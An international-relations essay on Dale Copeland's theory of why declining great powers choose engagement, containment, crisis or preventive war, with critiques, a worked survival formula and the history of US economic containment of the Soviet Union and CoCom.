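# Containment and crisis as a declining state's options short of major war, with the case of US controls on AI chips and firms

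## Why a great power may act before it has declined

In international relations, a declining state is a great power that expects its power to fall relative to a rival's. Its economy and army may both still be growing, but its leaders worry that the rival, the rising state, is growing faster. Some declining states have come to terms with the rival, and others have gone to war while they were still stronger. *The Origins of Major War* (Copeland 2013, first published in 2000) tries to explain the difference. Copeland argues that leaders consider future as well as present power, so a great power may take its most dangerous steps when it is strongest. The argument also bears on current US policy. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models.

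### Major war and who starts it

Copeland's theory covers only the largest wars. Wei Zongyou's (2002) Chinese review of the book, *对大战起源的另一种现实主义解读* ("Another realist reading of the origins of major war"), lists three attributes of a "major" war in Copeland's sense: every great power in the system takes part, they fight at the highest intensity, and one or more of them may well cease to exist as a sovereign state. Ten episodes qualify, from the struggle between Athens and Sparta to the Cold War, which Copeland includes although the two superpowers never fought the war they prepared for. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and the Vietnam War killed enormous numbers of people but do not qualify, because they stayed bilateral or regional.

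Realists, who explain relations among states mainly by power, already had three accounts of such wars. Copeland, in a book in the series *Cornell Studies in Security Affairs*, borrows from all three but finds each inadequate. Classical realists expect war when one state far outweighs the others and peace when power is balanced. Yet two evenly matched alliances went to war in 1914, and Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs all fought as near equals. Neorealists point to anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, and to the number of great powers. Those conditions can stay the same for decades, so they cannot explain why a long peace breaks down when it does. Hegemonic stability theorists do consider change over time, and they blame the rising challenger, which has nearly caught up with the leading state and wants the status and rewards that the existing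 order denies it.

Copeland replies to this last group that a rising state does better by waiting, and most of his theory follows from this. In a few years the state will be stronger, it will lose less in a war, and it may be able to get what it wants without one. This is true even of a state that cares more about prestige than safety. But for a state that expects to decline, each year of delay worsens the odds. The state most likely to start a major war is therefore the one that leads in military power and expects to lose that lead. It starts a preventive war, which leaders begin because they fear having to fight or yield later from a weaker position. (A pre-emptive war, by contrast, is a first strike by a government that believes an attack on it is imminent.) Copeland finds this pattern in both world wars and in all seven major wars he identifies before 1900.

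### Three kinds of power, three forms of decline

A state can be ahead in one respect and behind in another, so Copeland divides power into three kinds:

- Military power is the armed strength a state can use now. By one estimate that Copeland cites, Germany in 1914 had almost as much of it as Britain, Russia and France combined.
- Economic power is the total of a state's economic activity, which gross national product measures roughly. China's was growing two or three times as fast as any other great power's when Copeland wrote, and he expected it to pass that of the United States within a few decades.
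- Potential power is everything a state could later turn into economic output, such as people, raw materials, technology, schooling and undeveloped land. Russia before 1914 had a huge population and territory and was only part of the way through industrialising.

A state's different kinds of power can decline at different times. In the form of decline that Copeland calls entrenched relative stagnation, a state's economic, technological and social foundations fall steadily behind those of its rivals, and its military position eventually follows. The Soviet Union of the 1980s is a familiar example.

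A state may also hold a military lead while having a weaker economic base than its rival. Even if nothing is going wrong at home, the rival can overtake it by turning its greater population, land or industry into armed strength. Copeland reads the documents as showing that Germany was in this position towards Russia before both world wars. German leaders believed from about 1904 that they had the better army, but they also watched Russia industrialise and concluded that time was on Russia's side.

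In the milder case of power oscillation, a state loses ground for a while because a rival has a run of success in an arms race or wins over an ally. The state can often recover that ground by arming faster or finding allies of its own.

Wei reports that Copeland treats stagnation and the weak economic base as deep and inevitable, and oscillation as neither. Leaders who face an oscillation will generally take a harder line or provoke a crisis but will hardly ever choose war. Wei writes that a preventive war generally follows the other two forms of decline, which is a stronger claim than the theory requires. Copeland argues only that a major war becomes more likely the further a state expects to fall and the surer its leaders are that no milder measure will stop the fall.

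Both conditions must hold because a major war is so destructive and risky. A state that expects to decline a little and then level off will still be reasonably safe, so it has no good reason to risk its existence. If the expected decline is steep but new investment or a new ally could halt it, those remedies are far less destructive than war. War begins to look rational only when leaders expect to end up at a rival's mercy and see no other way out.

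Decline by itself is a poor predictor of war. Defense One (2018) described research by the political scientists Joseph Parent and Paul MacDonald, who found that declining states mostly retrench: they cut their forces and avoid armed conflict. Retrenching helped most of them restore their standing, while the states that refused to retrench never recovered theirs. Rising states generally did not treat a weakening rival as an inviting target. These findings count against any theory in which decline leads directly to war. They are less of a problem for Copeland, who expects a major war only where the decline looks deep and irreversible and the state is strong enough to fight, though they show that this combination is uncommon.

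In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), Jack Levy tied the strength of the preventive motive to several expectations, including how fast the state's military power will fall, how far behind it will end up, and how likely a later war is. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), finds that large and rapid shifts of power can cause war even between states that know everything relevant about each other. The speed of a decline matters separately from its depth, because a state that loses a great deal of power over fifty years has time to adjust its commitments, while one that loses as much in five does not.

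Copeland applied the test to the United States and China in the book's final pages. The United States then led in every kind of power, and by Wei's account Copeland judged engagement with China sensible for the time being. He thought the real choice would come ten or twenty years later if China kept growing. Whether American leaders then turned to containment would depend less on China's goodwill than on how deep and irreversible they believed their country's decline to be.

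### Why a peaceful rival does not settle the matter

In Copeland's theory, a rising state's growth can threaten others even if it wants only to trade and to be left alone, because states want security and are uncertain about what other states will want in future. The rising state's present government may be entirely sincere, but its successors will inherit the army and the economy it has built. Copeland's later books keep this idea. Responsible Statecraft's *Why great powers fight, and why they cooperate* quotes him on the need to keep assessing "the likelihood of the other being nasty rather than nice."

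James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* shows that the difficulty remains even without that uncertainty. Two governments may understand each other's motives perfectly, know that those motives will never change, and both prefer to avoid the costs of war. The rising state will still be able to demand more once it is stronger, and it will have every reason to do so. It can promise today to hold back, but no court or police force stands above states to enforce the promise. Scholars call this inability to make a binding promise about the use of future power the commitment problem.

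A declining state therefore fears the settlement it will have to accept when its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear invasion. Fearon's example is the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled so much oil that it could have dictated terms to countries that depended on that oil, though it would not have gone on to invade the United States. One could predict that leverage without knowing anything about Saddam Hussein's later intentions.

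The problems that Copeland and Fearon describe call for different remedies. If the declining state worries about what its rival may come to want, evidence of the rival's character has some value, and years of restraint by the rival may calm that worry. Such evidence does not ease Fearon's commitment problem. Fearon suggests that the rising state might instead limit or hand over some of the sources of its new strength, though this is a lot to ask of a government that is gaining power. He interprets the old European custom of "compensation" this way, since a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

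Fearon's main example is 1914. German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would back the Slav states of the Balkans more boldly and so endanger the Austro-Hungarian Empire, which had a large and restless Slav population. Russia might in principle have promised restraint. Fearon thinks such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing, because Austria would have had to accept a bolder policy from a stronger Russia despite any agreement.

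Scholars disagree about how far this fear drove Germany into war, and their disagreement bears directly on Copeland's theory. In the forum *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Copeland argues that by the summer of 1914 Germany alone among the great powers preferred a general war to the existing peace. He points to a change in Germany's conduct. Berlin held Austria back in the Balkan crisis of 1912–13 because the German army's expansion and the Kiel Canal were unfinished, but in July 1914, with German military power at its peak, it urged Austria on against Serbia. On 6 July the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told his secretary that Russian power was growing rapidly and that an attack on Serbia could lead to a world war.

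The historian Marc Trachtenberg accepts that Berlin was thinking in preventive terms but sees the same thinking in Paris and St Petersburg. In his account, no government sought a general war, but each risked one to win concessions, and by the end of July none would back down. The historian Stephen Schuker agrees with Copeland on Germany's responsibility but disputes the basis for its fear, since German leaders had no intelligence that a rearmed Russia would turn hostile. Robert Jervis, who introduced the forum, thought their fears were not unreasonable.

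Fearon's own view is closer to Trachtenberg's. He doubts that preventive logic caused the war by itself, but thinks it made Berlin much more willing to risk one. There is strong evidence that German leaders feared Russia's growth, but the evidence that this fear made them want a general war, rather than gamble on a smaller one, is much more debatable.

### The choice is wider than war or peace

When there are several great powers, a declining state is likely to start a major war only if it is much stronger militarily than the others, since it may have to fight them all at once. When there are only two, it may attack if the two are equally strong, and sometimes even if it is weaker, because no third power is strong enough to change the outcome.

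Even with that refinement, a theory that predicts only when states start major wars leaves out most of what declining states do. Copeland complains that in most theories leaders have only two choices, war or no war. This fits the nuclear age badly, because a government that expects nuclear retaliation has little reason to start an all-out war on purpose, however bleak its forecasts. It may still do things that make such a war more likely. Copeland finds that in each of the main crises of the early Cold War, the state that foresaw its own decline began the dangerous period. His own range of options runs from soft-line engagement through hard-line containment and crisis initiation to preventive war. Steven Walker's *Strategies of Prevention*, a dissertation on how dominant states respond to challengers, also replaces the yes-or-no question with a range of choices.

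## The four options and the rule for choosing among them

Copeland's four options run from mild to severe. The mildest is soft-line engagement, in which the declining state accommodates its rival, trades with it and tries to reassure it, and does nothing to slow its growth. Leaders who choose this option hope good relations will make the rival's future strength less dangerous. They also avoid the expense of a confrontation and gain time to recover at home.

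Hard-line containment is sustained pressure short of force. The government builds up its own arms, gathers allies and tries to deny the rival goods, technology or territory, so that the rival gains on it more slowly or not at all. Copeland treats Harry Truman's policy towards the Soviet Union in 1945 as hard-line containment.

A government that initiates a crisis deliberately starts a confrontation that could lead to war, hoping to make its rival reverse a particular threatening step. John F. Kennedy's government did this in 1962 when it blockaded Cuba to get Soviet missiles off the island. A crisis is therefore most useful against something the rival can undo, such as a deployment or a new alliance. An ultimatum cannot shrink a rival's population or slow its industrial growth. This helps explain why Copeland expects crises when a state is suffering a power oscillation.

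Preventive war aims to destroy or permanently reduce the rival's power while the declining state still has the stronger army. Robert Gilpin, a leading hegemonic stability theorist, called it the most attractive response to decline because it eliminates the source of the problem. MacDonald and Parent quote that judgement in *Twilight of the Titans* (2018) to argue against it.

Walker arrives at a similar scale from different cases. At the mild end, the dominant state does nothing or gives in to the challenger's demands. Beyond that, it can contain the challenger with a mix of rewards and punishments, coerce it through prolonged diplomatic pressure, or go to war. Walker counts inaction as a response because some governments can do little about a rising rival. Walker's coercive diplomacy lasts longer than a Copeland crisis, which is a short, risky attempt to win a single concession. The resemblance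 between the two scales suggests that one can accept the idea of a range of responses without accepting the rest of Copeland's theory.

### Three risks and one rule

Leaders who choose among these options face three risks. They may start a major war and lose it. They may stay at peace but keep declining until the rival can attack them or dictate terms. They may also choose a policy short of war that escalates into a major war neither side intended at the outset.

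An option that reduces one of these risks usually increases another. Engagement is the least likely to provoke a war, but it also does the least about the decline. Containment and crises do more to protect the state's position, but with a rising risk of unintended war. A successful preventive war would end the decline, but fighting it puts the state's survival at risk. Copeland presents combining decline and inadvertent escalation in a single decision as an advance on earlier structural theories. In a later book, which Responsible Statecraft reviewed, he describes states as trying to reduce both the danger of a spiral of misunderstanding and the danger of doing too little to build up their power.

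Leaders can compare the options by how each affects their state's chance of survival. Henripin (2007), in *Taking Strategic Interactions Seriously*, a thesis on shifts of power between great powers, reports that Copeland's states maximise their "expected probability of survival". Leaders therefore prefer the mildest policy they expect to preserve their state's position. A harsher policy carries more danger of unintended war, so it is worth choosing only if it does enough more to stop the decline to justify that risk. The worse the decline leaders foresee without strong action, the harsher the policy they will accept.

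Copeland, as MacDonald and Parent quote him, gives two reasons why a declining state does not simply appease its rival with concessions. Concessions that give up relative power reduce the state's chances in any war that still happens, and the commitment problem makes any goodwill they earn unreliable.

Robert Powell's 1999 model leads to nearly the opposite advice. Henripin describes it as a game in which two states divide something they both want. In each period the declining state either attacks or offers a concession, and the rising state either accepts it or attacks. If both sides know everything relevant, the declining state keeps conceding just enough to make war unattractive to its rival, and they almost never fight. Henripin objects that Powell assumes the concessions leave the balance of power unchanged. Powell also assumes that the losses from fighting are at least as large as the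 whole shift of power, which by itself leaves almost no reason for preventive war.

Powell and Copeland therefore disagree partly about what the declining state gives away. Recognising a rival's status barely weakens the state militarily, so its government can do it repeatedly. But handing over a naval base or an important technology may make the next demand harder to resist.

### A worked example

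The following formula and its numbers are an illustration, not Copeland's own. Suppose that a policy has a chance *e* of causing an inadvertent major war, which the state has a chance *w* of surviving. If no war happens, the state has a chance *d* of declining deeply, and if it does, a chance *s* of surviving as a sovereign state. A state that avoids both war and deep decline survives for certain. Then:

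Survival chance = e·w + (1 − e)·[d·s + (1 − d)]

Let *w* be 0.05, since few states would survive an all-out nuclear war, and let *s* be 0.5.

| Option | Chance of inadvertent war (*e*) | Chance of deep decline (*d*) | Survival chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-line engagement | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Hard-line containment | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| Crisis initiation | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Preventive war | war is certain | – | 0.05 |

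Under containment, for example, there is a 5 per cent chance of war, and the state survives one such war in twenty, which adds 0.0025 to its overall chance of survival. In the other 95 per cent of cases, its chance of survival is 0.9, made up of a 0.8 chance that it never declines deeply and a 0.1 chance that it does but survives. These cases add 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so the total is just under 0.86.

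Containment is the best option here because it reduces the chance of deep decline by forty percentage points and raises the chance of war by only four. A crisis reduces the chance of decline by another ten points but adds fifteen points to the chance of war, and war is so deadly that the added risk outweighs the benefit.

Now suppose that containment works badly and leaves a 0.5 chance of deep decline. Its value falls to 0.715, so the crisis, still at 0.77, becomes the better choice. It remains better as long as its risk of war is below about 0.26, up from about 0.10 when containment was working. The crisis is as dangerous as before, but leaders will tolerate a higher risk of war because containment has become less valuable.

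With the original figure for containment, engagement becomes the best option if the chance of deep decline under engagement falls below about 0.27, perhaps because the rival's economy is slowing. The same is true if *s* rises above about 0.91, which means that a state could decline a long way and still be fairly safe. Much of the disagreement between supporters of engagement and supporters of containment is about these two quantities, and the rival's present behaviour is only indirect evidence about either.

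Preventive war beats a milder policy only if the chance that decline will destroy the state, *d* × (1 − *s*), is greater than the chance that the war will, 1 − *w*. With the nuclear figures above, this never happens, because even if decline is certain, it has a 50% chance of destroying the state, while the war has a 95% chance.

Before nuclear weapons, a state with the best army in the system might have put its chance of surviving a major war at 0.7 and its chance of surviving a deep decline at 0.2. War would then beat any policy that left the chance of deep decline above 0.375. Those figures correspond to Copeland's two conditions for major war: *s* is low when the decline is deep, and *d* stays high under every milder policy when the decline is inevitable. (The formula gives a state the same odds in a war it chooses as in one it stumbles into. A state that picks its moment would probably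 do somewhat better.)

Leaders do not know these numbers, and small errors can reverse the choice. If the true risk of war in the crisis is 0.3 and not 0.2, the value of the crisis option drops to 0.68, slightly worse than engagement. There has never been a nuclear war between great powers, so no government can estimate that risk from past frequencies. Even the decline may be hard to see. Walker notes that scholars disagree about how well leaders judge their own country's relative position. Charles Kupchan considers political elites perceptive about such changes and willing to respond to them, while Aaron Friedberg, who studied Britain around 1900, seems to have less confidence in them.

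The formula also holds *e* and *d* fixed for each policy, though both depend on how the rival responds. Henripin criticises Gilpin's theory for similarly setting out one state's costs and benefits without working through the other's response. A rival under containment might arm faster, which would raise both *e* and *d*.

Henripin's main complaint about Copeland's rule is that it is based only on survival. He argues that leaders who followed it would do anything to avert even a tiny chance of destruction, including start a preventive war. The conclusion about war does not follow, because war also endangers survival and may be by far the worst option, as in the table. But the complaint is sound when other goals are at stake. A government that strictly followed the rule would give up any amount of prosperity or freedom to improve its odds of survival by one point, and it is hard to think of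 one that behaves this way. The rule is more believable when the options differ greatly in danger than when they are similarly dangerous and one requires a large sacrifice of other goals.

Walker explains the choice by three causes inside the state: the limits of its power, the constraints of domestic politics and the beliefs of its rulers. His model also assumes prospect theory, the psychological finding that people care more about losses than about equal gains. Leaders who think this way may gamble to avoid a loss when they would wait under Copeland's rule. Two governments with the same forecast of decline could therefore choose different policies, which a theory based on power alone cannot explain.

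### What the four options leave out

*Grand Strategies of Declining Powers* (MacDonald and Parent 2021) instead lists five strategies: expansion, bluffing, binding, retrenchment and appeasement. Most of these fit somewhere on Copeland's scale. Appeasement, or conceding what the rival wants, is a form of soft-line engagement. So is binding, if it means drawing the rival into treaties and institutions that restrict how it can use its strength. Bluffing, or keeping up commitments the state can no longer defend and hoping nobody tests them, amounts to containment without the means to carry it out.

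Expansion is harder to classify, because the declining state may seek new territory far from its main rival. France tried this in the late nineteenth century. According to The Federalist's *The Case For Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment After Trump* (2019), a favourable review of *Twilight of the Titans*, French land grabs in the Mediterranean pushed Italy toward Germany.

The serious omission is retrenchment, in which a state reduces its commitments to match its reduced power. At home it may cut military spending, reorganise its forces and reform its institutions. Abroad it may bring troops back, settle disputes that could lead to war, and hand allies more of the work of defence. Gilpin thought retrenchment was too dangerous to be common, because it reveals weakness. He also wrote that statesmen who faced a choice between declining and fighting had mostly fought.

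MacDonald and Parent found instead that most declining great powers retrenched. *Resurrecting Retrenchment* (2011), a Belfer Center policy brief, identifies eighteen cases since 1870 in which a great power fell at least one place in the ranking of economic output and stayed down for five years or more. Between eleven and fifteen of these states (61 to 83 per cent) retrenched, depending on how one classifies the doubtful cases. Their book uses a revised list of sixteen cases, in which thirteen states retrenched, two kept to the status quo and one expanded.

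The faster a state declined, the more drastically it retrenched, so the brief also contradicts the idea that a worse decline leads to harsher action. Declining powers were 26 per cent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute, and markedly less likely to escalate the disputes they were in. This is direct evidence that states do not normally respond to decline by starting crises.

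Other figures in the brief are more ambiguous. Over five years, declining powers reduced their military personnel by 0.8 per cent on average, while other great powers increased theirs by 2.1 per cent. The declining powers' military spending still grew, but by 2.2 per cent, compared with 8.4 per cent for the others. Great powers in steep decline also signed about twice as many alliance agreements as the average. MacDonald and Parent count reliance on allies as retrenchment because it shares the burden of defence, but an alliance may also be a means of containment if the allies have the same rival.

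Russia after 1905 was retrenching and balancing against a rival at the same time. It had lost a war to Japan and gone through a revolution. *Decline or Renewal?* (Zelikow 2019), a review of MacDonald and Parent's book, describes how Russia gave up some of its ambitions in East Asia, settled an old rivalry with Britain and strengthened its alliance with France. By MacDonald and Parent's standards this was successful retrenchment, and within a few years Russia's national income was 97 per cent of Britain's. German leaders saw the recovery as the growth of a dangerous enemy, and Russia's agreements with Britain and France as encirclement.

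Retrenchment can therefore accompany any of Copeland's options. Admiral John Fisher, who led the Royal Navy before the First World War, argued that Britain could not be strong everywhere and had to be supreme in the decisive theatre. In 2011, MacDonald and Parent similarly advised the United States to reduce its deployments in Iraq and Afghanistan and to put the Asia-Pacific ahead of Europe and the Middle East. A government that followed this advice would be retrenching, and it might also end up with more forces to contain China. A state that retrenches may be taking either a soft or a hard line towards its main rival, so we cannot simply count the 61 to 83 per cent as choices of engagement.

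The evidence that retrenchment works is weaker than Defense One's *What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline* (2018) suggests. In the 2011 data, only six of the fifteen states that retrenched recovered their former rank. None of the states that refused to retrench recovered, but there may be as few as three of them. If retrenchment made no difference, three states picked at random from the eighteen would still have about a 27 per cent chance of including none of the six that recovered.

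MacDonald and Parent also argue against preventive war on grounds that do not depend on the counts. A shallow decline is not threatening enough to justify a war, and a deep one usually has social and economic causes at home that defeating a foreign rival does not cure. Leaders would thus be most willing to fight when fighting could do the least good. MacDonald and Parent add that a rising power has its own reasons to avoid war, since its growth depends on domestic institutions that a great war would strain, and an early bid for dominance would unite other states against it.

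This argument is convincing for a stagnating state like the Soviet Union in the 1980s. It is less convincing for Germany before 1914, because a victorious Germany could have stripped Russia of some of the land and people that made it a threat. Preventive war makes more sense when a state is declining because of its rival's potential than because of its own weakness.

### How often decline leads to a hard line

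Copeland's cases cannot show how often declining powers take a hard line, because he chose them for their outcomes. They are nine major wars and the Cold War, with its gravest crises. Suppose a hundred great powers foresaw a decline and ten of them started major wars. A historian who studied only those ten wars would find a declining state behind each one. But the historian would learn nothing about the ninety states that did something else, and so could not tell that only one in ten declining states started a major war.

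The selection of cases is less of a problem for Copeland's claim about who starts major wars. It makes sense to test that claim by examining the wars, and a clear example of a rising state starting one would count against it. He can also compare the same country at different times, as he does with Germany in 1912–13 and July 1914. But Henripin notes that scholars dispute Copeland's reading of several of the histories, so even this claim is less secure than support from nine cases out of nine would suggest.

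Estimates of the risk of war vary widely with the choice of cases. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, which accompanies a book by the political scientist Graham Allison, lists sixteen rivalries over five hundred years in which a major rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve of them (75 per cent) ended in war. In their 2011 brief, MacDonald and Parent found that only one to four of their eighteen cases (6 to 22 per cent) involved war close to the change of rank. Allison's list includes only dramatic contests for the leading position, whereas MacDonald and Parent include any great power that slipped a place in the economic ranking, even if it was never near the top.

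Defense One argues that losing first place may differ from falling from third to fifth, because the leading state sets many of the rules that others follow. It also points out that Britain is the declining power in six of the book's sixteen cases and Germany the rising power in eight, so the high rate of retrenchment may partly reflect British skill at managing decline. Two of the book's six detailed case studies cover Britain as the leading power, in 1872 and 1908, so there is some evidence about the top position, but only from one country.

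MacDonald and Parent choose their cases in a way that favours their conclusion. They include a state only after it has lost economic rank and stayed down for five years, so their data omit states that only feared a decline and states that went to war soon enough to prevent one. Copeland's theory is about exactly these states. Zelikow observes that the data leave out Germany's fear of decline in 1914 and American worries about decline in the 1970s. He would rather collect the occasions when a country seriously debated its own decline, since leaders respond to what they believe about their position. His list would include the years from 1949 to 1954, when the United States considered preventive war among its options.

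Zelikow thinks such a collection might be three times as large and would still support the view that decline is usually manageable. His own examples from China are mixed. During the Great Leap Forward of 1958–62, when China was presumably losing ground to the United States, Mao Zedong's government completed its break with Moscow and attacked India. After the Cultural Revolution had weakened China relative to the Soviet Union, Mao's government retrenched and sought better relations with Washington.

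Walker's dissertation has a sample closer to the right kind, because it follows states over long periods that include many years of peace. Walker uses a standard index of national capabilities to measure the relative decline of Britain from 1816 to 1914, Russia and the Soviet Union from 1816 to 1997, and the United States from 1816 to 1996. Three countries are too few to give a reliable rate, but Walker finds that declining states generally preferred preventive action without military force. Much of what they did therefore falls in the middle of Copeland's range, where a government tries to hold its rival back without fighting it.

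## Hard-line containment: slowing a rival's growth

Containment in Copeland's sense starts with a forecast that a rival will become much stronger. The heads of the US armed services made such a forecast about the Soviet Union in May 1944, when it was still an ally. In a letter quoted in the Department of State's September 1944 briefing paper *Anglo-American-Russian Relations*, they wrote that Russia's "heretofore latent" strength was developing phenomenally, that the change would probably prove epochal, and that it had not yet reached the limit of Russian resources. Copeland would call this the growth of a state with great potential power.

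Denying a rival technology, credit and materials slows its growth. Arms spending and alliances make its strength harder to use but do little to stop it growing. If the rival cannot buy an advanced machine, it has to build one, which takes engineers and skilled workers away from other projects. Without credit, it has to export before it can import, so its new factories open later.

In *Compound Containment*, a study of how leading powers respond to challengers, Kim (2022) separates containment's military tools from its economic ones. Since the American diplomat George Kennan introduced the term in 1947, most writers have used "containment" to mean the military effort to stop another power from expanding. Kim calls the policy "compound" when a government adds economic restrictions meant to weaken the rival's material capacity in the medium to long term. Copeland's hard-line containment is closer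 to this compound version because it aims to limit the rival's growth.

The sender also loses trade, and that loss can cancel the benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival's economy is half the size of the sender's and grows by 6 per cent a year, while the sender's grows by 2 per cent. The rival catches up in about 18 years. If an embargo cuts the rival's growth to 5 per cent and doesn't slow the sender's, catching up takes about 24 years. If the sender also loses half a percentage point of growth, the embargo delays the rival by only a little over two years, and if the sender loses a full point, there is no delay. Kim therefore expects a leading power to restrict trade only when it can inflict the larger loss. Its ability to do so depends mainly on whether each side can find other countries to trade with.

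Containment also makes the rival more hostile. Its leaders may take an embargo as a sign of worse to come and respond by arming faster or tightening their hold on neighbouring states.

### The American turn against the Soviet Union

Harry Truman's government used all of these tools against the Soviet Union, starting with credit. According to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Evolution and Interpretations*, Washington had promised Moscow a loan for postwar rebuilding. It delayed the loan, then linked economic help to the future of East-Central Europe's governments, and never lent the money. Kim notes that Britain did receive a similar credit. The Soviet Union had received some $11 billion in supplies under Lend-Lease, the American programme of aid to allies, whose terms applied only during the war. In January 1946 Averell Harriman, the US ambassador in Moscow, warned against any more separate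 economic deals until the two governments reached a general understanding.

Kim reports that the US government then planned to enlarge the army from 542,000 to 790,000 people by June 1948 and to buy 1,165 aircraft. The United States also paid to rebuild Western Europe through the Marshall Plan, partly as a counterweight to Soviet power, and in 1949 it joined most of the recipients in forming NATO.

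In late 1947 the United States decided to cut off trade with the Soviet bloc. Harriman, by then Secretary of Commerce, proposed to the National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign policy, that the country stop shipping the bloc anything that was scarce at home or would add to Soviet military potential. To avoid open discrimination, he suggested declaring all of Europe a "recovery zone" and licensing exports only to countries that justified their needs and met other conditions, which officials knew Moscow would not do. Truman approved the plan in December. From 1 March 1948, every shipment to the Soviet Union and its satellites needed its own licence, even if the goods were plentiful in the United States, according to the Department of Commerce's *Export Controls to Eastern Europe*.

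By Kim's figures, the government licensed $116,574 of commercial exports to Eastern Europe in April 1948, compared with average exports of about $27 million a month the year before. One of two official analyses of the policy circulated in Lay (1951), *Memorandum by the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council*, gives a lower 1947 total of $207.5 million, or about $17 million a month. Even from that lower base, average monthly exports had fallen by about 85 per cent by 1950.

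The United States could easily do without Soviet trade. It had sold the Soviet Union only about $150 million of goods in 1947, and countries rebuilding after the war would buy all the machinery it could make. The import it most needed to replace was manganese, which is essential for making steel and came mostly from the Soviet Union. American buyers turned to India and other suppliers, and in 1949 they could obtain 1.4 million of the roughly 1.6 million tons required. The Soviet Union had no comparable substitute for American machinery, because the other industrial countries needed nearly everything they made.

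US officials did not expect the cut-off to change Soviet conduct, and they never told Moscow which actions they were punishing. In a report that Kim cites, the State Department argued that the Soviet population was used to a low standard of living and that its government could keep it there. The department thought export controls could still slow Soviet industrial development, and with it the growth of the country's capacity for war.

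One of the analyses that Lay circulated, by the State Department's intelligence office, sorts goods by the effect an embargo on them would have. The bloc would struggle to maintain its existing output without imported copper, ball bearings or spare parts, and to expand it without complex machine tools, precision instruments or equipment for power stations and oil drilling. An embargo on machine tools is therefore a clearer attempt to limit growth than an embargo on copper.

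The same analysis shows that the United States could do little alone. In 1950 the Soviet bloc, including China, still imported about $1.7 billion of goods from the rest of the world, a level that had been fairly stable in recent years. These imports equalled little more than 1 per cent of the bloc's output, but most were goods its industry badly needed. The bloc also bought banned goods covertly, at higher prices.

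### Whether Truman moved first

Copeland argues that the United States started this confrontation in 1945 because its leaders feared where Soviet growth would lead. In his account, Truman did not think Stalin was inherently hostile. Truman wrote in his diary at the Potsdam conference in July 1945 that he could deal with him. Copeland argues that Truman expected a harder line to set off a spiral of mutual hostility but chose it anyway because waiting seemed more dangerous.

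Other scholars treat Soviet conduct as the main cause of containment. The Western armies disbanded hastily after the war, while the Soviet Union kept its forces near wartime strength in Eastern Europe and the Far East. The historian John Lewis Gaddis treats Stalin's murderous rule at home as the key to his foreign policy. Kim, who like Copeland explains policy mainly by power, writes that Soviet expansion in Eastern Europe and communist pressure on Greece, Turkey and the Middle East provoked the American response. He also dates containment to 1947, so the United States could have been responding to two more years of Soviet actions.

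An essay in The New York Review of Books describes Soviet aims as more defensive. After its enormous wartime losses, the Soviet Union may have wanted above all to rebuild, close off the invasion routes from the west and prevent a German revival. Kennan and other State Department experts on the Soviet Union recognised these security interests in the 1940s. If this account is right, it supports Copeland's view that American leaders could fear Soviet power without believing Stalin was bent on aggression.

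The documents can settle part of the dispute. The 1944 letter shows that senior Americans foresaw Soviet growth before the quarrels of 1945 and 1946, so they did not invent the fear afterwards to justify a policy. But the service chiefs recommended the opposite of containment, urging the United States to do its utmost to keep Britain and Russia cooperating. They warned that if either country tried to attach parts of Europe to itself, the two might eventually fight, and that even a private Anglo-American agreement on such matters could be a step towards such a war. They also thought the United States could not defeat Russia in Europe but was itself in no danger of defeat and occupation, a much milder prospect than the decline Copeland's theory requires for a major war.

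The Department of State's *List of papers* for the Potsdam conference shows that officials attached this letter to a briefing paper dated 28 June 1945, more than two months after Truman took office. The forecast was therefore compatible with a cooperative policy, and something else must have helped turn the government towards a hard line. Soviet conduct is an obvious candidate, but the change of president may also have mattered. Historians still disagree about whether Truman continued or reversed Franklin Roosevelt's Soviet policy, the question Miscamble addresses in *From Roosevelt to Truman*.

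The history of the loan also fits Copeland's account poorly. Washington linked the credit to the politics of East-Central Europe, so it was, at least officially, bargaining over Soviet conduct. The evidence that Washington wanted to limit Soviet growth as such is much stronger for late 1947, when it cut off most trade without making any demand. But by then Moscow had refused to join the Marshall Plan, and Kim reports that this refusal strengthened Harriman's case.

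American records can establish the order of American decisions and the reasons officials gave each other, but not what Stalin would have done if he had received the loan. The chiefs' warning also does not prove that Truman foresaw a spiral and accepted it. The evidence therefore supports Copeland's argument that fear of Soviet potential shaped American policy better than his argument that the United States moved first.

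### CoCom and its record

Western Europe supplied almost half of the Soviet bloc's imports from outside the bloc in 1949, so the American embargo could do little without Western European help. Washington negotiated first with Britain, then with France and several smaller countries. Britain and France proposed a shorter list of banned goods than the Americans wanted, and members of the US Congress pressed for a ban on such exports by any country that received Marshall Plan aid. The governments agreed on a tentative common list by late 1949. The Europeans accepted the American list a year later, after the Korean War broke out and made them more afraid of a Soviet attack.

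The body they created was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) examines its record for lessons about controls on China. CoCom's members were the United States, Japan and the NATO countries except Iceland, and Australia became the seventeenth member in 1989. No treaty bound them, because several governments wanted to play down their discrimination against the Soviet bloc.

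CoCom members met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of goods whose export they would restrict. Most disputes concerned "dual-use" technologies such as computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery, which have both civilian and military applications. A related committee, ChinCom, did the same for exports to China. CoCom disbanded in 1994.

A member could ask for an exception if it showed that an item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to have a military use. During the US–Soviet détente of the 1970s, members made thousands of such requests a year. The Nixon administration let an American firm, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped them build more accurate missiles. Once the United States asked for more exceptions, its partners did too, and some members ignored the rules.

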